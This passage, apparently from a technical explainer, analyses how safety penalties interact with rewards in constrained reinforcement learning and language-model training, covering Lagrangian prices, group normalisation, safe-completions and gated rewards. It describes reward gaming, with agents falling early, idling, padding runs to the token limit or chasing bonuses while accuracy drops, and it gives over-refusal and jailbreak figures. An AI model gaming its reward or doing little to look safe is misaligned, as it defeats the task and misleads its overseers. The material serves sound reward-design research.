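up to a maximum of $\tau$, a constant that the designer chooses. With $\tau = 10$, the price is 0.1 when the cost is 1 below the limit, 1 when it is 0.1 below, and 10 from 0.01 below onwards. Unlike the adjustable price, this one doesn't adapt to the scale of the reward. If a violation gains more than $\tau$ per unit of cost, even the maximum price won't deter it.

Yang and colleagues compared the method, PCPO, with several others on four simulated robots with speed limits. The table compares PCPO's results, averaged over six training runs, with those of a standard algorithm that uses an adjustable price.

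| Robot | Cost limit | Return, adjustable price | Cost, adjustable price | Return, PCPO | Cost, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 | 259 | 1,342 | 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 2,785 | 295 | 3,572 | 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 | 467 | 3,752 | 449 |
| Half cheetah | 450 | 3,303 | 515 | 3,747 | 432 |

PCPO stayed below the limit and had the higher return on all four robots. The barrier may not account for the whole difference, because PCPO also gives the agent an exploration bonus near the limit. An older barrier method had higher returns than PCPO on the ant and the cheetah but exceeded the limit on both.

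If the program holds the policy fixed and solves for the price exactly, the price is 0 when the cost is below the limit and the highest value allowed when it is above, as in the car example. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces this jump with a smooth response. The price becomes positive once the average cost plus a second average of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes with high returns, exceeds the limit. If the limit is 25 and every episode has a cost of 13, the sum is 26 and the price is already small but positive. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the weights, but multiplying every return by 10 does.

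On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera, PPO with this price earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping its average cost within the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to make the price respond to collision risk before collisions happened. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to compare each view of the road with phrases such as "about to crash". They then added the average score over a round of training to the price update. When they replayed the training records without this term, the price changed by at most 0.00036.

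An average over a whole round discards the order of events, so a warning just before a collision counts the same as one just after it. Better image recognition wouldn't have solved the problem. In the race-car task, the term amounted to lowering a limit of 25 by about 0.001. The scores also didn't rise before collisions in that task.

### Limits that no policy can meet

Suppose even the most careful driver crashes in 20% of episodes, and the limit is still 0.1. The excess is then at least 0.1 in every round, so with $\eta = 10$ the price rises by at least 1 per round forever. A limit of zero has the same effect in any task where some risk is unavoidable. Tessler and colleagues therefore cap the price. They acknowledge that if training never reaches a policy within the limit, the constraint only pushes the agent towards lower cost, with a strength that depends on the cap.

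A very high price leaves the task reward with almost no influence. PID Lagrangian, as *CSPO* (2026) describes it, divides the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$ to limit the size of the updates. At a price of 99, the task reward gets 1% of the weight and the cost gets 99%. ICLR Blogposts gave the CartPole agent a cost for leaving the left side of the track and set the price to 1,000,000. The agent moved the cart quickly to the right to tip the pole to the left, then made no attempt to balance it.

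### Ending the episode to stop the cost

A rising price can also turn a positive reward negative. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step and incurs a cost of 0.05 per step for overloading its motors. Over 1,000 steps its cost is 50, and the limit is 25. Once the price passes 20, the net reward per step is negative, and if a fall ends the episode, the robot does best by falling immediately. Its total cost is then nearly zero, well within the limit. The designer can prevent this by giving the fall a separate cost, or by making every episode the same length, as Ray and colleagues did.

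The reward on the last step has to be chosen carefully even when the constraint covers the unsafe ending. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) gives the example of an agent that earns −1 per step on its way to a goal. The agent can choose among three routes, and the constraint allows up to a 90% chance of ending in an unsafe state. The table gives each route's return for different rewards on entering that state, and the risks can be calculated from these returns.

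| Reward for unsafe ending | No risk | 10% risk | 87.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −3.8 | −3 |
| −10 | −8 | −4.8 | −11.75 |
| −100 | −8 | −13.8 | −90.5 |

When the reward for an unsafe step is 0, the agent uses nearly all of its risk allowance because ending early saves steps. When the reward is −100, the agent takes the long way round even though the constraint permits a shortcut. Van Havermaet and colleagues consider the middle route the right one, and the agent takes it only when the reward is −10. To fix this, they remove the unsafe step's reward from the learning signal so that the constraint alone governs safety.

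The result in the first row is partly due to the 90% limit, which is too high if a risk of 87.5% is unacceptable. With a limit of 20%, the agent would choose the middle route at a reward of 0 as well as at −10. At −100 it would still take the long way, because the designer would be penalising the same risk in both the reward and the constraint.

### Low cost from doing little

When the task reward is sparse, an adjustable price has one advantage over a fixed penalty: it can fall after the robot stops trying. The untrained robot arm from earlier, which breaks something in half its attempts, does better by keeping still once the price exceeds 0.02. An idle arm breaks nothing, so if the limit is 5%, the price falls until trying scores better than keeping still. By the arithmetic of the car example, the arm would try in about one round out of ten. With a limit of zero, the price would never fall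 and the arm would stay idle. Even with a positive limit, a network that has learned to keep still may not start moving again when the price drops, because its training has included few successes.

Ray and colleagues' results for Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, fit this pattern, although their tasks also rewarded partial progress. Without constraints, PPO learned to walk and earned high returns. With an adjustable price, its average return was 0.0 on the same scale, and its cost was close to the limit. The wheeled Car robot, which doesn't have to learn to walk, still earned 0.37.

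Inactivity can make a method look safer than it is. Tetteh and Fleming also used CLIP to give a reward bonus for views that resembled good driving. In the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% under PPO-Lagrangian to 19.4% with the bonus. In the easiest setting, it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. Part of the improvement in the hardest setting may come from cars that barely drove, since 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it.

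The link was clearer in their race-car task. None of 1,000 test episodes completed the first of the track's seven stages. Average cost and average distance travelled had a correlation of 0.978 across six methods, so the methods with the lowest cost were mostly those that moved least. Two methods that travelled further than the rest accounted for much of this correlation. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

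## Safety terms in language-model training

A language model in training usually receives one score for a whole answer, whereas a driving agent collects reward on every step. The model therefore can't escape negative rewards by stopping early, and a violation doesn't forfeit later reward, so the one-step conditions for subtraction and multiplication apply. However, the training program often rescales the scores before the model learns from them, which can cancel the effect of a penalty's size.

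### Scores relative to the group

A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the program scores each one. It then computes the group-normalised advantage of answer $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

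Adding 10 to every reward in the group or doubling every reward changes nothing, because the mean also rises by 10 in the first case and $\sigma$ also doubles in the second. The designer can therefore put zero anywhere in the finished reward and use any units.

The sign of the task reward still matters because the program applies the penalty before it normalises the rewards. Suppose four answers each have a task reward of −1, and the program halves the reward of the one that breaks a safety rule. The rewards are then −1, −1, −1 and −0.5, and the advantages are −0.58 for each of the three other answers and +1.73 for the violation. The penalty has raised the violation's reward by half a point. Normalisation can't undo this mistake, and it turns the small bonus into a strong incentive to break the rule.

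### Four failed answers

Now suppose the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All four answers are wrong, and one also contains a violation.

| Penalty | Rewards | Advantages | Advantages without dividing by $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Subtract 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, −0.1 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, −0.075 |
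| Subtract 10 | 0, 0, 0, −10 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −7.5 |

A product gives the model nothing to learn from, since all four rewards are equal. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ so that they don't divide by zero.)

With subtraction, the mean is $-c/4$. The clean answers are $c/4$ above it, the violating one is $3c/4$ below it, and $\sigma$ is about $0.43c$. Dividing by $\sigma$ cancels $c$ and leaves advantages of 0.58 and −1.73, so a penalty of 0.1 produces the same update as a penalty of 10. Even the smaller penalty is as strong as the task reward, because a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones has advantages of 1.73 and −0.58.

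If all four answers contain the violation, an equal penalty on each one also cancels out. The model can then learn to avoid the violation only if the penalty varies with severity, or if the model sometimes writes an answer without the violation by chance.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives a general version of this result for agents that receive a small shaping reward. The shaping reward is $\lambda$ times the change in a potential, so it adds up to at most $\lambda$ over an episode. This bound doesn't limit the shaping reward's influence on training. In a group where every attempt fails, the advantages hardly depend on $\lambda$ unless the shaping reward and the other penalties vary by similar amounts. If one of them varies much more than the other, it sets $\sigma$ and dominates the update. In the training runs, which normalised over individual steps, some advantages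 had magnitudes between 5 and 9.

### When some answers succeed

Suppose instead that two of the four answers are correct and one of those two contains the violation.

| Penalty | Clean success | Success with violation | Each clean failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Halve | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Multiply by 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Subtract 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.89 | −1.00 |
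| Subtract 10 | 0.74 | −1.72 | 0.49 |

The product now penalizes the violating answer, because there is some task reward to take away. A subtracted penalty of 0.1 is too small, because the violating answer still has a high advantage and training makes it more likely.

With the penalty raised to 10, the model learns a lot about avoiding the violation but very little about getting the answer right. In a group of four, no answer can have an advantage below −1.73, so beyond a certain size the penalty can hardly lower the violation's advantage any further. Instead it shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. The clean success leads the clean failures by 2.10 when the penalty is 0.1 but by only 0.25 when it is 10.

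If advantages are not divided by $\sigma$, the clean success has an advantage exactly 1 higher than the clean failures, whatever the penalty. The penalty's size then matters in every group, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, a penalty of 10 gives the violating answer an advantage of −7, and updates that large can make training unstable.

### Helpfulness times safety

Developers of chat models usually have to combine a helpfulness score and a safety score. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) on the safety score if the prompt was likely to draw unsafe answers or the safety score was below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score otherwise. This rule works like a gate whose floor varies with the safety score, and it can misrank answers near the threshold. For example, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 would score higher than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

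OpenAI's method for GPT-5 multiplies the scores instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it as a replacement for training that taught models either to comply or to refuse. With that training, the decision depended heavily on how the user phrased the request. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a material used in fireworks when the question sounded neutral, but refused to give them when the request sounded more suspicious.

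The new reward judges the answer rather than the request:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that complies fully with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

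The table shows how this works for a request that the model should not fulfil, with made-up scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Instructions with some details left out | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The first two answers get the same reward. If helpfulness meant only doing what the user asked, every safe answer to this request would score about 0, and so would every severe violation. A multiplicative penalty can deter violations only if the model has a safe way to get a positive reward, and credit for indirect helpfulness provides one.

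The margin also depends on the refusal's helpfulness score. If the refusal in the last row earned only 0.4 for helpfulness, the partly redacted instructions would score higher overall. A designer who uses this formula therefore has to check the helpfulness scores of good refusals as carefully as the safety scores of bad answers.

Neither score can be negative, so a safety violation never increases the product. It could if helpfulness ranged from −1 to 1.

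### What OpenAI's comparisons show

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and an AI grader judged four answers to each prompt.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a 1-to-4 scale. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones.

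Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts without being told which model had written each answer. They judged safety for themselves instead of using OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Production: o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Production: GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

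GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results support the training method as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the effect of multiplying the scores. The production models differ in architecture, data and general ability. The controlled pair is more closely matched, but safe-completion training also includes a supervised stage that teaches three kinds of response, including a refusal that redirects the user. That stage alone could account for much of the gain in helpfulness. The AI grader's scale also favours the new method on malicious prompts, because it gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with concrete alternatives a 3. To isolate the effect of multiplication, a developer would have to keep both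 scorers and the supervised stage fixed, and compare $h \cdot s$ with a weighted sum and with a gate.

### A gate that depends on the plan

In *AUDITPLAN*, the model writes a safety plan in which it labels the request as benign, a jailbreak (an attempt to bypass the model's safety training) or an attempt to extract hidden instructions. It also commits to answering, refusing or deflecting. The base reward depends on both the plan and the answer.

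| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 0 |

The paper's intended order, from best to worst, is a safe answer with a correct plan, a safe answer with a wrong plan, an unreadable plan, and unsafe behaviour, but its scores produce a different order. When the plan is wrong, a safe answer scores lower than an unsafe one, and an unsafe answer scores 2 points higher with a wrong plan than with a correct one.

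Group normalisation makes the first of these problems worse. If all four plans are wrong and one answer is unsafe, the base reward is −0.5 for each of the three safe answers and 0 for the unsafe one, which gives the unsafe answer an advantage of +1.73.

Five further terms can correct the ranking of safe and unsafe answers. They score safety, leaks, the plan, usefulness and format, each from 0 to 1, and the program weights each score separately before adding it to the base reward. A safe answer with a wrong plan earns at least as much total reward as the unsafe one if these weighted terms give it at least 0.5 more. If only the safety score differs among the five, by a full point, the weight on safety must exceed 0.5 for the safe answer to rank higher.

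The gate worked better than a weighted sum of the same five terms. On a model with 3 billion parameters, 24.0% of jailbreaks succeeded with the weighted sum and 11.6% with the gate. The model refused 11.0% of benign requests with the weighted sum and 2.0% with the gate. A model trained on the answer alone, with no plan, let 20.5% of jailbreaks through and refused 15.6% of benign requests. The share of readable plans rose from 64% before reinforcement learning to 83% after it.

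The most informative ablation halved only the gate's values, to +1, −0.25 and −1, which doubled the relative weight of the five added terms. Halving the whole reward would make no difference, because the program normalises it within each group. With the gate's values halved, successful jailbreaks rose to 24.6%, about as many as with no gate. Among the other four variants, the rate was 11.8% for one with larger penalties and between 12.1% and 12.9% for the rest. Each variant had only one training run, so the small differences mean little.

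### A fixed score for unfinished runs

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su et al., 2026) trains agents that use tools such as search engines and file systems. A program checks each run against pass-or-fail criteria in four areas: which tools the agent used, what it passed to them, what it told the user and how helpful it was. Each area gets a score from −1 to 1, and the reward is their weighted average. A run that doesn't finish within the token limit gets −0.5 instead, and a run with empty final reasoning loses 0.6.

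The weights depend on the type of request. For harmful requests, they are 3 for tool use, 0.5 for arguments, 2.5 for the response and 0 for helpfulness. For sensitive requests, which are legitimate but risky, they are 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 2.5, in the same order. The table shows the resulting rewards if the list covers all four areas and the agent passes or fails each one completely.

| What goes wrong | Harmful request | Sensitive request |
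|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe arguments | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Unsafe response | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Unsafe tool use | 0 | 0.41 |
| Unsafe tool use and response | −0.83 | 0.06 |
| Unhelpful but safe | 1 | 0.41 |
| Safe and helpful, but empty reasoning | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unfinished | −0.5 | −0.5 |

On a sensitive request, an agent that helps the user but passes unsafe arguments to a tool scores 0.53, higher than the 0.41 for an agent that stays safe but doesn't help. A safe and helpful run with no reasoning scores 0.4, below every run with a single violation.

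Every unfinished run scores −0.5, whatever the agent did before it ran out of tokens, and this causes two further reversals. A careful agent that runs out of tokens scores lower than one that finishes after using a forbidden tool. On a harmful request, an agent that would otherwise score −0.83 can get −0.5 by rambling until it reaches the token limit.

These reversals may be rare in training. Training reduced Qwen3-8B's average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its accuracy on a test of ordinary tool use fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. An alternative reward, the product of yes-or-no checks, reduced the risk score to 24.2%. Training with the product reward broke GLM-4.7-Flash, which scored 0 on the tool-use test. A reward of +1 for safe runs, −1 for unsafe ones and −0.5 for unfinished ones also broke the model, so the zeros in the product are not enough to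 explain the failures. Loye and colleagues attribute them to the coarseness of both rewards.

They also removed the score for one area at a time. Without the score for responses, overall safety on Qwen3-8B fell from 84.1% to 72.1%, and without the score for tool use it fell to 78.4%. Removing the score for arguments raised safety to 90.3% but reduced accuracy on ordinary tool use to 75.7%. They did not vary the −0.5 for unfinished runs in this ablation or in a second one on how to set the weights.

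### Keeping penalties outside the gate

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book by Verma (2026), describes a search agent that collected bonuses while its answers got worse. The agent's reward added a correctness score, measured by F1, to a bonus for grounding answers in what it had found, and subtracted penalties for cost, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. After 1,000 steps, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

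Verma's gate multiplies the extra terms by a factor that grows with F1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1)\times \text{extras}$$

The factor is 0 when the answer is completely wrong, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. This stopped the hacking. In an ablation without the gate, training did not collapse, but accuracy was lower.

The gate affects penalties differently from bonuses. A completely wrong answer gets 0 whether the agent made one well-formed search or fifty malformed ones. If the penalties are large enough, a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one. With extras of −2, a perfect answer scores $1 - 0.73 \times 2 = -0.46$. A perfect answer scores below 0 whenever the extras total less than about −1.37, so a designer should check how negative they can get.

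Verma's warning that the gate stays shut on very hard tasks is an argument from the formula, and the four failed answers above bear it out. For agents that carry out long tasks on websites, he recommends a different arrangement:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{safety}} - R_{\text{loop}} + g \times \text{bonuses}$$

The safety term and the penalty for repeating actions apply whether or not the agent succeeds. The gate $g$ applies only to bonuses, such as a reward for finishing in fewer steps. As a result, in a group of failed attempts, an attempt that includes a forbidden action scores lower than one that doesn't.

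### Combining before or after normalising

Subtracting the penalty from the task reward before normalising makes the penalty's size cancel out in groups where every response fails the task. In groups where some responses succeed and others fail, the penalty outweighs the task reward. Several papers from 2026 instead normalise each score within the group and then add the results.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a loss of information in ordinary GRPO. Suppose two answers are scored on two requirements, with 1 point for each requirement satisfied. If one answer satisfies neither, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it satisfies one or both. GDPO normalises the scores for each requirement separately, so satisfying both gives twice the advantage of satisfying only one. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts.

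For the four failed answers, the task scores are all equal and contribute nothing. The violation scores contribute 0.58 for three of the answers and −1.73 for the other, multiplied by the safety weight. A weight of 0.1 now has a tenth of the effect of a weight of 1, at least before the final rescaling. In the mixed group, the clean success keeps its lead of 2 over the clean failures however large the safety weight is.

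Liu and colleagues found that their method beat ordinary GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They also tried ordinary GRPO without dividing by $\sigma$. In the tool-use task, the model trained this way learned to make correct calls about as well as one trained with their method, but failed to learn the required format.

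Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, study the same choice when the price of a violation is a Lagrange multiplier. If the program combines the scores first, a price of $\lambda$ has an effective weight of

$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the spread of the violation score and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined score. Raising one price changes $\sigma_S$, which also changes the effective weight of the task reward and every other constraint. In a group of failed answers with a single constraint, $\sigma_S$ equals $\lambda\sigma_C$, so the effective weight is 1 whatever the price. The program can go on raising the price without any effect on these groups.

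Their method normalises first. In a grid world with lava, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, it kept closer to the limits and performed the task as well or better. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same order to train robots in a simulated world. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), on visual reasoning, notes that separate normalisation helps even with fixed weights, but that only adjustable weights can enforce a limit.

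*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) points out that normalising scores before combining them changes their relative weights depending on each score's spread, whereas combining first preserves the relative weights the designer chose. If half the answers in a group contain a violation, normalising first puts a violating answer 2 points below a clean one. If one answer in sixteen does, the gap is 4.1, so each violation counts for more as violations become rarer. That may suit a safety rule, but the designer didn't choose it. A penalty weight that adjusts to how often violations occur, rather than to the normalised scores, can compensate, but a fixed weight can't. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also objects that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting goals can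 still interfere with each other.

Verma tested four versions of his own similar method on the search agent, and none did better than the gated sum. One version crashed and another ran out of memory, which weakens the evidence. His explanation is that separate normalisation gave correctness no more influence than minor matters such as repeated searches. That suggests giving correctness a larger weight, though Liu and colleagues found that weights don't always help when one goal is much easier than another.

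*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes reducing the weight of any goal the model has nearly achieved. This makes sense for a formatting rule, but it would weaken a safety penalty just as violations became rare, so a designer would probably want to exempt safety.

For goals of unequal difficulty, Liu and colleagues propose giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. Safety is often the easier goal, because a model can satisfy most safety rules by refusing. Applying this gate would then make the safety reward depend on task success, and four failed answers in a group would again all score 0.
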